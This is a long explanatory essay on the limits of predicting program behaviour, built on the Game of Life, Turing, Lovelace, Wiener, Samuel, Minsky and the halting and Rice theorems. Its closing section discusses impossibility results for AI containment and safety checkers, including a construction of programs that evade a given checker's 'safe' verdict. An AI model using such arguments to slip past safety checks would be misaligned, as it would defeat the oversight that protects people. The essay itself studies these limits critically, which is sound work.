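# Whether a program's behaviour can be predicted from its rules

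## What it means to predict a program's behaviour

A computer program is a set of written instructions that a machine carries out exactly. The program's text and its input together determine what it will do, but whether someone who knows both can say in advance what it will do depends a good deal on what "predict" means. The Game of Life, a system of rules that the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised, is simple enough to show both points.

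Life runs on an endless square grid. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, four along its sides and four at its corners. Time passes in steps called generations, and all the cells change at the same moment. Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced the game to the public and gave its rules. A cell will be live in the next generation if it has exactly three live neighbours now, or if it has exactly two and is already live. Otherwise it will be dead.

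Three live cells in a horizontal row form a pattern that Conway called a blinker. The middle cell has two live neighbours and stays live. Each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so both become live. No other dead cell touches more than two live cells, so the rest stay dead. The row is now vertical, and by the same reasoning it becomes horizontal again at the next step.

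```
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. # # # .      . . # . .      . # # # .
. . . . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
generation 0   generation 1   generation 2
```

Generation 2 has the same grid as generation 0, and the same rules apply to it, so the blinker is horizontal in every even generation. We therefore know that it will be horizontal in generation 1,000,000 without any more counting.

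Conway's R-pentomino has five live cells, two more than the previous pattern, and its first step is just as easy to work out. The centre cell dies because it has four live neighbours, the other four stay live, and two dead cells come alive.

```
. # #          # # #
# # .          # . .
. # .          # # .
generation 0   generation 1
```

When Gardner's column appeared, Conway had followed this pattern for 460 generations and it had not settled. Gardner's later book chapter, *The Game of Life, Part I*, credits Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan of Case Western Reserve University with first finding that it takes 1,103 generations to settle. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* lists the remaining objects as eight blocks, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf, a ship and six gliders (small patterns that travel diagonally), which together have 116 live cells. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game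 of Life* (Alcover, 2016) gives a count for each generation, which also stays at 116 after generation 1,102.

From generation 1,103 onward, the blinkers keep blinking and the gliders keep flying outward. Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* counts this configuration as final because everything left is stable, oscillating, or a glider that will never hit anything. The R-pentomino is therefore as easy to predict from then on as the blinker, and will have 116 live cells at generation 1,000,000, for example. The earlier generations are harder to predict. Experience with small patterns is a poor guide to them, since every other connected pattern of up to five cells settles within ten generations, according to LifeWiki. Recognising the parts does not help much either. By generation 40 some of the debris has formed two halves, one of which would become four blinkers and the other four beehives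 if each had the grid to itself, but they collide and produce a large cloud of new growth.

### Program, state and input

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described programming as constructing a table of instructions for a machine to carry out. He illustrated the general idea with a machine much simpler than a computer. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions. A lever outside can stop the wheel, and a lamp lights up in one of the positions.

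The *state* of a program is everything it has stored at one moment, enough, together with the next input, to fix the next step. For Turing's wheel the state is its position, and for Life it is the whole grid. An *input* is whatever reaches the program from outside: the lever for the wheel, and for Life the starting pattern and nothing after it. A *deterministic program* is one whose present state and input fix its next state. If s(t) stands for the state at step t and i(t) for the input, some fixed rule F gives

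s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)).

*Behaviour* means the sequence of states and outputs that a program produces on a given input or in given surroundings.

Life belongs to a family of programs called cellular automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines them by four features: a grid of cells, a finite set of states for each cell, a next state that depends only on the cell's neighbourhood, and one fixed rule that updates all the cells step by step.

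*Simulation* means working out behaviour by carrying out the program's steps one after another, on paper or on another machine. It is dull work and easy to get wrong. In his 1970 column, Gardner reported that six of the twelve five-cell patterns vanish before the fifth generation and three turn into a set of four blinkers. He later corrected the figures to five and four.

A *prediction* is a correct answer to a stated question about a program's behaviour, reached before the program exhibits that behaviour. Simulation can therefore count as prediction if the simulator reaches the answer before the program does. Turing similarly argued that a digital computer can work out what any discrete-state machine will do from that machine's table, if the computer has enough storage and runs fast enough.

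### Why a fixed outcome may still be unpredictable

The rules of the Game of Life and the five starting cells of the R-pentomino determine all 1,103 generations of the pattern, but in 1970 nobody could say how they ended. These facts are consistent because rules can determine an outcome without anybody being able to work it out.

People have often taken determinism to mean predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the claim that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter, a definition that does not mention a predictor. But in the early nineteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the idea by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. The philosopher Karl Popper later included prediction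 in his definition of determinism, which *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) treats as a plain confusion. Determinism and predictability are closely related for an intelligence with unlimited powers of calculation, but for human beings and other finite predictors they are, according to the encyclopedia, "simply not logically connected at all".

A program's output can also be predictable when its next state is not fixed. Turing described a computer with a random element, one of whose instructions might be to throw a die and store the result. Suppose a program on such a computer throws the die, ignores the number and prints the word "done". The throw means that the program's next state is not fixed, but anyone can predict its output.

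A deterministic physical system can be unpredictable because nobody can observe its state. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* gives the example of a perfectly regular clock in a locked drawer. A system can also be unpredictable because nobody can measure its state precisely enough. Turing observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought machines with sharply separate states did not have this problem, and he was right about errors too small to flip a switch. But an error of one whole cell in the Game of Life can greatly change the outcome. Seven live cells in the shape of a letter H die out on the sixth generation. Gardner reported that if the centre cell is moved up by one, the pattern runs for 173 generations and leaves thirteen separate objects.

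Someone studying the R-pentomino knows the rules and the exact state of every cell, and lacks only the result of calculating what follows from them.

Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how the modeller defines inputs and behaviour. For example, a program that reads the computer's clock is deterministic if the clock is counted as an input, but looks erratic if it is not.

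### Which question about behaviour

Gardner wrote that Conway wanted rules that would make the population's behaviour "unpredictable". The word has several meanings, and a program can be predictable in one sense but not in another.

Predicting a single run is different from predicting what happens for all possible inputs. The fate of the R-pentomino is a question about one run, and the answer is the 116 cells. Whether any finite pattern can grow without limit is a question about every pattern. Conway conjectured that none could and offered $50 for a proof or disproof by the end of 1970. No number of runs that settled down could have proved the conjecture, but a single pattern that kept growing would disprove it, and a team around the programmer Bill Gosper found one. Even a narrow family of inputs can be hard to predict. Conway tracked single rows of live cells up to a length of twenty. Rows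 of fourteen and fifteen vanish, sixteen gives eight blinkers, seventeen gives four blocks, and eighteen and nineteen vanish again. Anyone who starts one of these rows now can predict the outcome from his results, but they give no hint about a row of twenty-one.

A question about the state at a given step also differs from a question about what happens eventually. "Is this cell live at generation 500?" can be answered by computing each generation in turn. Influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per generation, so the answer depends only on the starting cells within 500 of the chosen one, a square of about a million cells. Working inward from that square takes about 167 million single-cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do easily. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* states that, for cellular automata in general, a computer that performs one operation at a time can answer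 this kind of question in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps.

The question "Will this cell ever be live?" sets no limit on the number of steps. If the answer is yes, a simulation will eventually show it. If the answer is no, the simulation may keep going, and the person watching can never be sure from that evidence alone. In 1970, for example, Conway could describe the R-pentomino at any generation up to 460 but could not say whether it would ever settle. *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) separates the problem of finding a cell's state after t steps from the problem of whether one pattern can ever lead to another. The second problem can be undecidable, which means that no single procedure always stops with the right answer.

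A prediction can cover a program's exact history or only one property of it. Conway also started a row of thirty-five live cells, in seven groups of five with single gaps between them. We can predict without a simulation that the pattern will be symmetrical, left to right and top to bottom, at generation 200. Every cell has as many live neighbours as its mirror image, so the two always change in the same way, and symmetry in Life can never disappear. Conway did not know how many cells would be live when the pattern settled. According to Gardner, a computer run showed that the population peaks at 492 in generation 283 and that the pattern settles after 323 generations with 192 live cells.

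A short answer is not always a cheap one, however. Whether the R-pentomino has an odd or an even number of live cells at generation 600 takes one word to state, and the obvious way to find out runs through all 600 generations. Alcover's list of counts begins 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11, which does not look like a series anyone could continue by eye. (Whether some shortcut exists is a further question.)

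A prediction that is possible in principle may take more time or memory than is available. If Life is confined to a square of ten cells by ten, with everything outside permanently dead, a computer can in principle always determine whether a given pattern eventually dies out. The square has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, so within that many generations the pattern must either die or repeat an earlier state and loop from then on. The computer needs to store only one grid and a counter, but at a billion generations a second it would take around 40 trillion years to reach that limit. Most patterns in so small a square will presumably repeat far sooner, but the general guarantee is still 2¹⁰⁰ generations. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that the question for bounded regions is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount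 of memory, and nobody has found a method for such problems that is fast in every case. Real computers have vastly more states than a ten-by-ten square, and Turing put the number for the machine then running at Manchester at about 2 to the power 165,000.

Finally, a program may be closed or it may take input while it runs. Life is closed once the starting pattern is set. But suppose a visitor may switch on one cell of the blinker's grid at generation 500. Whether the blinker is still blinking at generation 1,000 then depends on the visitor. A lone cell far from the blinker dies at once and changes nothing. A cell added to the end of the row makes a row of four, which turns in two generations into a beehive, a ring of six cells that never changes. Turing spoke of predicting a machine from its initial state *and* its input signals. Without the signals, a forecast must either be conditional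 on what the visitor does or hold whatever the visitor does. One forecast of the second kind is that, by generation 1,000, the new cell cannot have affected anything more than 500 cells away.

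## Whether programmers can foresee what their programs will do

Conway chose every rule of the Game of Life but did not know how the R-pentomino would end. Programmers therefore do not always know what their programs will do, though people often assume they must. The reasoning behind that assumption looks sound, but we can find the step that fails by writing it out.

1. The programmer chose every rule in the program.
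2. Whoever chooses the rules knows them.
3. The program's behaviour follows from its rules and its input.
4. So a programmer who knows the input knows the behaviour.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expressed in grand terms the idea that the programmer chooses everything. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976) described the programmer as a creator of universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". Weizenbaum thought no playwright or emperor had ever commanded such obedient actors or troops.

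All three premises are true of Life. But they concern facts that Conway knew, and the conclusion concerns a consequence of those facts. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them.

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, call this *logical omniscience*. It is a problem for them because a standard theory of knowledge, which goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, implies it. In that theory a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the person's information leaves open. Write Kp for "the person knows that p". If p logically implies q, then q is true in every situation in which p is true, and so

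if Kp, and p implies q, then Kq.

The rules of Life and the R-pentomino's starting cells logically imply that the pattern settles with 116 live cells. The theory therefore implies that Conway knew this number all along, but he did not.

A weaker principle, that someone who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q, sounds more reasonable but gives the same absurd result when applied 1,103 times. Conway could certainly work out any one generation from the one before, but the principle leaves out the work, which takes time and can go wrong. Someone who gets 9,999 cells in 10,000 right, and has to work out a hundred cells in each generation, has about a one in 60,000 chance of reaching generation 1,103 without a mistake.

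One way to rescue the theory is to read it as an account of what a person's information implies, whether or not the person has noticed. On that reading, the programmer's information does imply the program's behaviour, but the implication can't be used as a prediction until someone has worked it out.

### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known remark on the subject in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform (quoted in Delacroix, 2021, *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*). The remark appears in Note G, the last of the long notes she added to her translation of Luigi Menabrea's French account of the Engine, where she warned readers against exaggerated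 ideas of the machine's powers.

Lovelace's claim is about where results come from, not whether we know them beforehand. Knowing how to order a machine to perform a calculation is different from knowing the answer. The same note sets out a plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics, and the engine would not be needed for this if the person who wrote the plan already had the numbers.

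Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in his 1950 paper, among the objections to the idea that machines might think. One variant was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he answered that nobody can be certain their own work is new either. He preferred the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it directly. Machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated what to expect of them or had calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise us on the false assumption that when a mind takes in a fact, all its consequences enter the mind too. The argument that programmers can foresee everything their programs will do depends on the same assumption, but leaves it unstated.

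Turing's reply works well against anyone who thinks programmers always know what to expect, but it shows little about machines, because his example is about his own haste. He would have been surprised less often if he had been more careful. He admitted that his reply would probably not silence the critic, who could say that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book, so if the critic is right about machines, authors deserve no credit for surprising their readers either.

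Delacroix, a philosopher of law and technology, objects that Turing answered a question Lovelace had not asked. She argues that a rainbow can surprise us without originating anything, and that a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising us. She also quotes a 1951 BBC broadcast in which Turing said he was inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something interesting that we had not anticipated. On that account, a result's originality depends on what the audience failed to foresee. Delacroix points out that a toddler is not original just because its mother cannot anticipate what it will do next.

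She thinks that to originate something, one has to understand the expectations other people share and challenge them in a way those people can follow. She therefore separates co-produced surprises, which somebody's effort at originality helped to produce, from surprises that depend only on how the observer interprets what happened. She also separates trivial surprises, which only expose a failed prediction or calculation, from non-trivial ones, which make us revise our understanding of something. Together these distinctions give four kinds of surprise, although she regards the boundaries as blurred. She discusses the examples in the top row of the table.

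| | Trivial | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends only on the observer's interpretation** | Turing's hurried calculations | Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo |
| **Co-produced** | An unexpected rhyme in a poem | A painting that changes how a viewer sees a familiar place |

In a 2016 match, the trained program AlphaGo played move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated. It was one of a vast number of moves that the rules allow, and it led experts to rethink how they played. Delacroix credits the experts with this change, since they could have dismissed the move as another oddity. She argues that only a surprise that is both co-produced and non-trivial bears on Lovelace's remark, and that machines have not produced any.

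She is right that Turing changed the subject. Her verdict on machines is harder to assess because it relies on a demanding definition of origination and on her judgement in 2021 that no machine could interpret shared expectations. Neither the definition nor the judgement matters much for prediction, where the important surprises are the ones she calls trivial. A program that opens a valve its author expected to stay shut can injure people even if the surprise changes nobody's understanding of valves.

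### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years after Turing's paper, the journal *Science* published an exchange about a program that played draughts (checkers in American English). Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used such programs to argue against the belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it.

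The simplest game-playing program, as Wiener described it, gives each legal move a score. It measures features of the resulting position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × pieces + w₂ × mobility + …

A game-playing program can score each move by weighting features such as pieces and mobility, then make the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to best match the games it won. Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three points of mobility, and another wins nothing but gains two. If a piece has a weight of 4 and mobility a weight of 1, the moves score 1 and 2, and the program makes the second. If learning raises the weight of a piece to 6, the scores become 3 and 2, and the program takes the piece, although nobody has edited its instructions.

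Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known program of this kind. He reported in 1959 that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. He supplied the rules of checkers, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete and partly redundant list of features that he thought might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a player. An earlier version that learned by rote improved steadily in openings and endings, but in the middle of a game it had no means of finding the quickest way to win. Samuel included the sense of direction because of this difficulty, according to a note in an annotated copy of *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

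The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says the program was never as strong as its reputation. But Wiener's argument required only that it beat its author, which he said took 10 to 20 hours. He concluded that such machines show originality, in their tactics and even in the weights they arrive at, and that their makers do not have fully effective control over them.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand how any machine works, but he worried that, because machines work faster than people, we may understand what a machine was doing only after it has finished. Being able to switch it off does not help someone who cannot tell when to do so. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

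In his September 1960 reply, extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel had written a program that could beat him, using weights he could not have supplied, yet he denied that it originated anything. These positions are consistent, because he claimed that everything the program did followed from its instructions, and this can be true however little the author foresees. Someone who writes down two ten-digit numbers and a multiplication sign has determined the product without knowing what it is. Wiener's evidence shows that an author may not know what will follow from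 the instructions and may not find out in time. The two men disagreed about whether a result that follows in this way can be original, but that is Lovelace's question, and a program can be hard to predict whichever of them is right.

Samuel's account has one gap. If a program learns from games against people other than its programmer, its final weights depend on their moves as well as on its instructions. It may still be true that nothing comes out that has not been put in, but those players also supply part of what goes in.

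Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears about the danger "largely unjustified" when commenting, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, on an older and more cheerful paper by Wiener. He also noted that Wiener, writing in 1952, had mistaken some difficult tasks for ones computers could not do.

### Programs with many parts and many authors

Samuel's program had an identifiable author. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT, argued in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) that larger programs often do not, and that it is a mistake to think of them as lists of steps.

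Minsky began with a program that is a list of steps, eight lines long, for finding the square root of a number X. It starts with a guess R = 1 and keeps replacing R with the average of R and X/R until R² is within 0.001 of X. For X = 2, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. Each line is clear, but Minsky pointed out that it takes mathematical analysis to show that the guesses get close enough to the root for the program to stop. For some inputs, such as X = −2, they do not. R² is never negative, so it always differs from −2 by at least 2, and the program never passes its stopping test.

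The program also contains a mistake, at least in the revised text of the chapter. Its last line prints V, the remaining error, when it should print R, so anyone who uses it to find the square root of 2 will get −0.000006. This may be only a typo, but it is a counterexample to the premise that whoever chooses the rules knows them. Programmers who know the rules they meant to write may not know the rules they actually wrote, which are the ones the computer carries out.

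Minsky compared a larger program to a set of courts of law. His example was Bertram Raphael's 1964 question-answering program, which had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". When the program receives "Dick has a chain", it passes the sentence to a separate procedure, which searches everything the program has stored. The procedure picks "has as a part" if the only chain on record is part of a bicycle, and "owns" if the only chain on record belongs to somebody. If the records show chains of both kinds, it checks whether Dick is more closely related to the known owners or to things like bicycles. If that fails, the program asks the user to rephrase.

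The answer therefore depends on the order of the conversation. Raphael acknowledged that the program would go wrong if it received "Dick has a chain" before "John owns a chain". With information only about the bicycle, it would treat the chain as part of Dick.

In a large program there may be many of these courts, and each can call on others. The programmer has written the rules for such appeals but, according to Minsky, has "only a sketchy idea" of when a particular court will be called upon. He thought that experienced programmers write for the members of "little societies" of processes, whose dealings with one another they can rarely envision in full. (Companies later ran large systems of rules in which such interactions became a practical problem.)

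Programmers can also change a program without understanding it. Warren Teitelman, then at MIT, wrote a program for the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The program's early attempts broke this rule. Teitelman then added advice to reject any arrangement with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank. This works because there are three of each, so unequal numbers on one bank mean that cannibals outnumber missionaries on one bank or the other. A programmer could add this advice without knowing much about how the rest of the program measured progress.

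If a colleague then adds a fourth missionary, the old advice will reject the position with two missionaries and one cannibal on the first bank and two of each on the second, even though it is safe. The colleague may never have read that advice and will see only that the program is missing solutions. Minsky expected this to happen more often as computers began to let several people work on one program from separate terminals. A programmer in this position "begins to hope instead of know". He wrote that "There isn't any one programmer", which he saw as the trouble with saying that a program does only what its programmer told it to do.

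Weizenbaum quoted both Minsky and Wiener in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which has a chapter on incomprehensible programs. In passages quoted in a Eurozine article, he described huge systems that teams build over many years. By the time such a system comes into use, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team can understand it any longer. People then rely on decisions whose criteria nobody knows. They also dare not change the system substantially, because that could break it beyond repair, so it can only grow. In an earlier essay, Weizenbaum (1975) described the same problem on a smaller scale, in the work of the obsessive programmer who builds without a plan. Each change makes some other part collapse, because the parts affect one another in "virtually fortuitous" ways.

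Weizenbaum doubted that programmers start out with much understanding of their systems, so the original team may not have fully understood theirs even before they left. In a passage from the 1976 book that his granddaughter Natalie posted on her website, he compared programming with ordinary writing, in which a writer may begin a sentence with "obviously" and then see that the point is not obvious. He thought that people often write programs to come to understand something, and that a computer exposes failures of logic that eloquent prose can hide.

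The size of these programs may matter less than whether they are based on a robust theory. In 1987 Weizenbaum gave Globus, a simulation of the world economy, as an example of a program nobody could properly comprehend. It had about ten thousand lines, and Eurozine notes that by 2013 the average iPhone app was about five times as long. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as saying that even huge systems need not be incomprehensible if they are models of very robust theories. A program that calculates eclipses might be very long, but an astronomer can say what it should print for next year without seeing the code. Nobody had a comparable theory of the world economy from which to work out what Globus should print.

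How well people understand a system also depends on what they want from it. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argued that incomprehensibility is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The clerks can predict what will happen when they book a seat, but the analysts have the much harder task of predicting what will happen when they change a line of code.

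### The programmer's mind and the program

We can sort these claims by imagining an ideal programmer who has read every line of a program, forgets nothing and makes no mistakes. Most of Turing's surprises would disappear, since they came from haste. It would no longer matter that a colleague wrote half the rules or that the original team had left. These obstacles are real and may be the most common in practice, but they are facts about people and how they organise their work.

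Samuel claims that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and inputs. This would be true even if nobody had ever read them, so it implies nothing about what anyone can foresee. Wiener compares how long the machine takes to act with how long a person takes to understand it. If the machine were fast enough, even the ideal programmer would understand it too late.

Even an ideal programmer would still have to work out what Minsky's courts will do. Reading every line of Raphael's program is not enough to tell how it will interpret "Dick has a chain", because that depends on the earlier sentences, and someone has to trace their effects. How much tracing is needed depends on the program and the question. Wiener conceded that people may understand any machine sooner or later, but this assumes that some amount of work would always be enough, and he gave no argument for that.

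## Questions about programs that no general method can answer

Turing showed in 1936 that no single method, however long it runs, can determine for every program whether that program will ever stop.

### The halting theorem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. Minsky's square-root program halts for X = 2 and runs forever for X = −2. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that always stops and correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Turing proved that there is no such procedure.

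The proof begins by assuming that there is a general method, H, for predicting whether a program halts. H takes the text of a program P and an input x, and outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Since a computer can carry out H, we can use H as part of another program. We can also give a program its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. H(P, P) is then the prediction of whether P halts when given its own text.

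Now write a program D that takes the text of any program P and does the opposite of what H predicts:

```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) = "halts":  loop forever
    otherwise:             stop
```

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H(D, D) is "halts" and stops if H(D, D) is "runs forever", so the prediction is wrong in both cases. Everything in D other than H is ordinary programming, so our assumption that H is always right must be false.

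The argument also shows how any attempt at H will fail. Suppose H simulates the program for a million steps and outputs "runs forever" if the program has not stopped by then. When D runs on its own text, it takes more than a million steps to carry out H. The simulated copy of D therefore hasn't stopped when the simulation ends, so H outputs "runs forever", and D stops. A better H would give the right answer for this D, but it would give the wrong answer for a new D built from it.

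Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, not of any single question in it. A given program either halts on a given input or runs forever, so either a very short program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the correct answer, though we may not know which.

Waiting can confirm that a program halts but not that it never will, as with the question of whether a Life cell will ever be live. No other method can confirm every case in which a program never halts. If one could, we could alternate its steps with those of a simulation of the program. One of the two would eventually finish, and we would have solved the halting problem.

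### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. A *behavioural property*, such as printing the square root of the input, depends on what a program does and not on how it is written. Having fewer than a hundred lines is not a behavioural property, and a computer can check it by counting.

Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever. A property of programs is behavioural if, whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. The theorem, as stated in the unreviewed preprint *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), is that a procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property only if all programs have that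 property or none do. Speed is not a behavioural property, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function, so the theorem does not cover it. We can decide whether a program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

"Never deletes a file" makes a good example for the proof. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q:

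```
Q:
    run P on x, using a pretend disk
    delete a real file
```

The pretend disk lets P run normally without touching any real file, so Q deletes a file only if it reaches its second line, which happens exactly when P halts on x. We could therefore use the checker's answer about Q to determine whether P halts on x. Since P and x could be any program and input, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

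The general proof works the same way. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input. We can assume that E is outside C, since a procedure that decides which programs are outside C also decides which are inside. Choose any program R in C. Let Q be a program that, given an input y, runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs R on y. If P halts on x, Q computes the same function as R and so belongs to C. If P runs forever on x, Q computes the same function as E and so is outside C. Deciding whether Q belongs to C would therefore decide whether P halts on x.

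Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not cover "never deletes a file", because a program may delete a file and then run forever without producing a final output. But the proof with the pretend disk does not depend on a final output.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, another unreviewed preprint, Pérez-Acle (2026) extends the theorem to visible actions of this kind and finds that the verdicts that evidence can ever confirm depend on the rule.

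| Rule for a program | Can one method eventually confirm every violation? | Can one method eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action, such as deleting a file | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The last rule requires the program to act, and it is harder to check than a prohibition. Suppose a program handles request number n by simulating P for n steps, then replies if P is still running and loops forever if P has stopped. If P runs forever, every request gets a reply. If P stops at step 5,000, request 5,000 and all later ones get none. Confirming that this program complies would confirm that P runs forever, which no method can do in every case. A program that replies only after P has stopped breaks the rule exactly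 when P runs forever, so no method can confirm every violation either.

### Why Life patterns are undecidable

Some systems, which computer scientists call *universal*, can run any program. An interpreter, for example, takes the text of any program and an input, and produces the result that the program would have produced. The halting theorem applies to universal systems too, even when their rules are very short.

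Conway and others showed that Life is universal by working out how to build a computer inside it. Streams of gliders carry the signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and collisions between the streams perform the logical operations. A mechanical procedure converts any program and input into a starting pattern that carries out the program's steps. The designer can add a part that fires a glider at a distant cell if the program halts, and arrange for nothing else to reach that cell.

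The distant cell then becomes live exactly when the program halts. A method that could answer "Will this cell ever be live?" for every finite pattern would therefore solve the halting problem. Whether a pattern eventually dies out is also undecidable, because the designer can make the pattern destroy itself when the program halts.

Particular patterns can still be predictable. The blinker obeys the same universal rules and anyone can predict it, and the R-pentomino's fate has been known for decades. The theorem concerns methods that must work on every pattern, including those built to act as computers.

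### What the theorems leave open

People can analyse some individual programs completely, such as Minsky's program with X = −2 or a program that prints a fixed message and stops. Nobody has yet worked out what some other short programs will do. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is that no such number exists, and there are no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program is harmless, and the halting theorem does not rule one out.

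An analyser can also avoid mistakes if it has a third answer, "unknown". A simple one might output "safe" if a program's text contains no command that could delete a file and "unsafe" if the program deletes a file within its first 1,000 steps. In all other cases it outputs "unknown". It is never wrong, though it may often be unhelpful. (Verifiers that admit only the programs they can prove safe work on the same principle.)

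No improvement will remove every "unknown" verdict. For any analyser that always stops and never gives a wrong verdict, it is possible to write a program that runs the analyser on the program's own text, then deletes a file if the verdict is "safe" and otherwise does nothing. "Safe" would be wrong because the program would delete a file, and "unsafe" would be wrong because it would do nothing. The analyser must therefore output "unknown", which means the program is in fact harmless. Pérez-Acle built programs on this principle for four simple checkers. None of the checkers judged its program safe, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps. Each program was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

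The proofs also assume that programs have unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The argument about a ten-by-ten square of Life applies to any closed deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory. If everything such a program stores fits in n bits, it has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it never will. Whether such a program ever halts or performs a particular action is therefore decidable.

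When n = 300, about as much memory as a line of 37 characters takes up, the limit is 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checks a billion steps a second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to reach it, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

A program that only adds one to a 300-bit number, repeatedly, passes through all 2³⁰⁰ possible values before it starts again. Simulating it to the end is hopeless, but anyone who reads it can see that it will never delete a file. 2³⁰⁰ is the number of steps needed for one general method, which is to run the program until it repeats.

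However, reading a program cannot always replace running it. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some of them, and must use at least roughly as much memory as those programs.

### Impossibility theorems about AI safety

Several researchers have applied these theorems to artificial intelligence. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper developed from a 2016 preprint of the same title. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The question is whether a program R, running on data D about the state of the world, will harm humans. Containing the program means letting it run only if it will not harm them.

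Their proof is the same as the one about deleting files, except that the program harms humans instead. It first runs an arbitrary computation in isolation, so it does harm if and only if that computation halts. To extend the result to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its data can include any program's input, and that its programming language has an instruction that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every instance, and that in practice we would have to accept some error rate, however small.

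This result is hard to apply to one actual machine, because the ability to simulate any program does not make a machine's behaviour undecidable. An interpreter that runs every program on a simulated disk can simulate anything, but we can tell from its design that it never deletes a real file. The theorem applies to a single machine only if the machine will run whatever program its data contain and let that program trigger the harm. The remark about errors also needs qualifying, because a checker that blocks every program it cannot clear need never let a harmful one through, although it will block some harmless ones.

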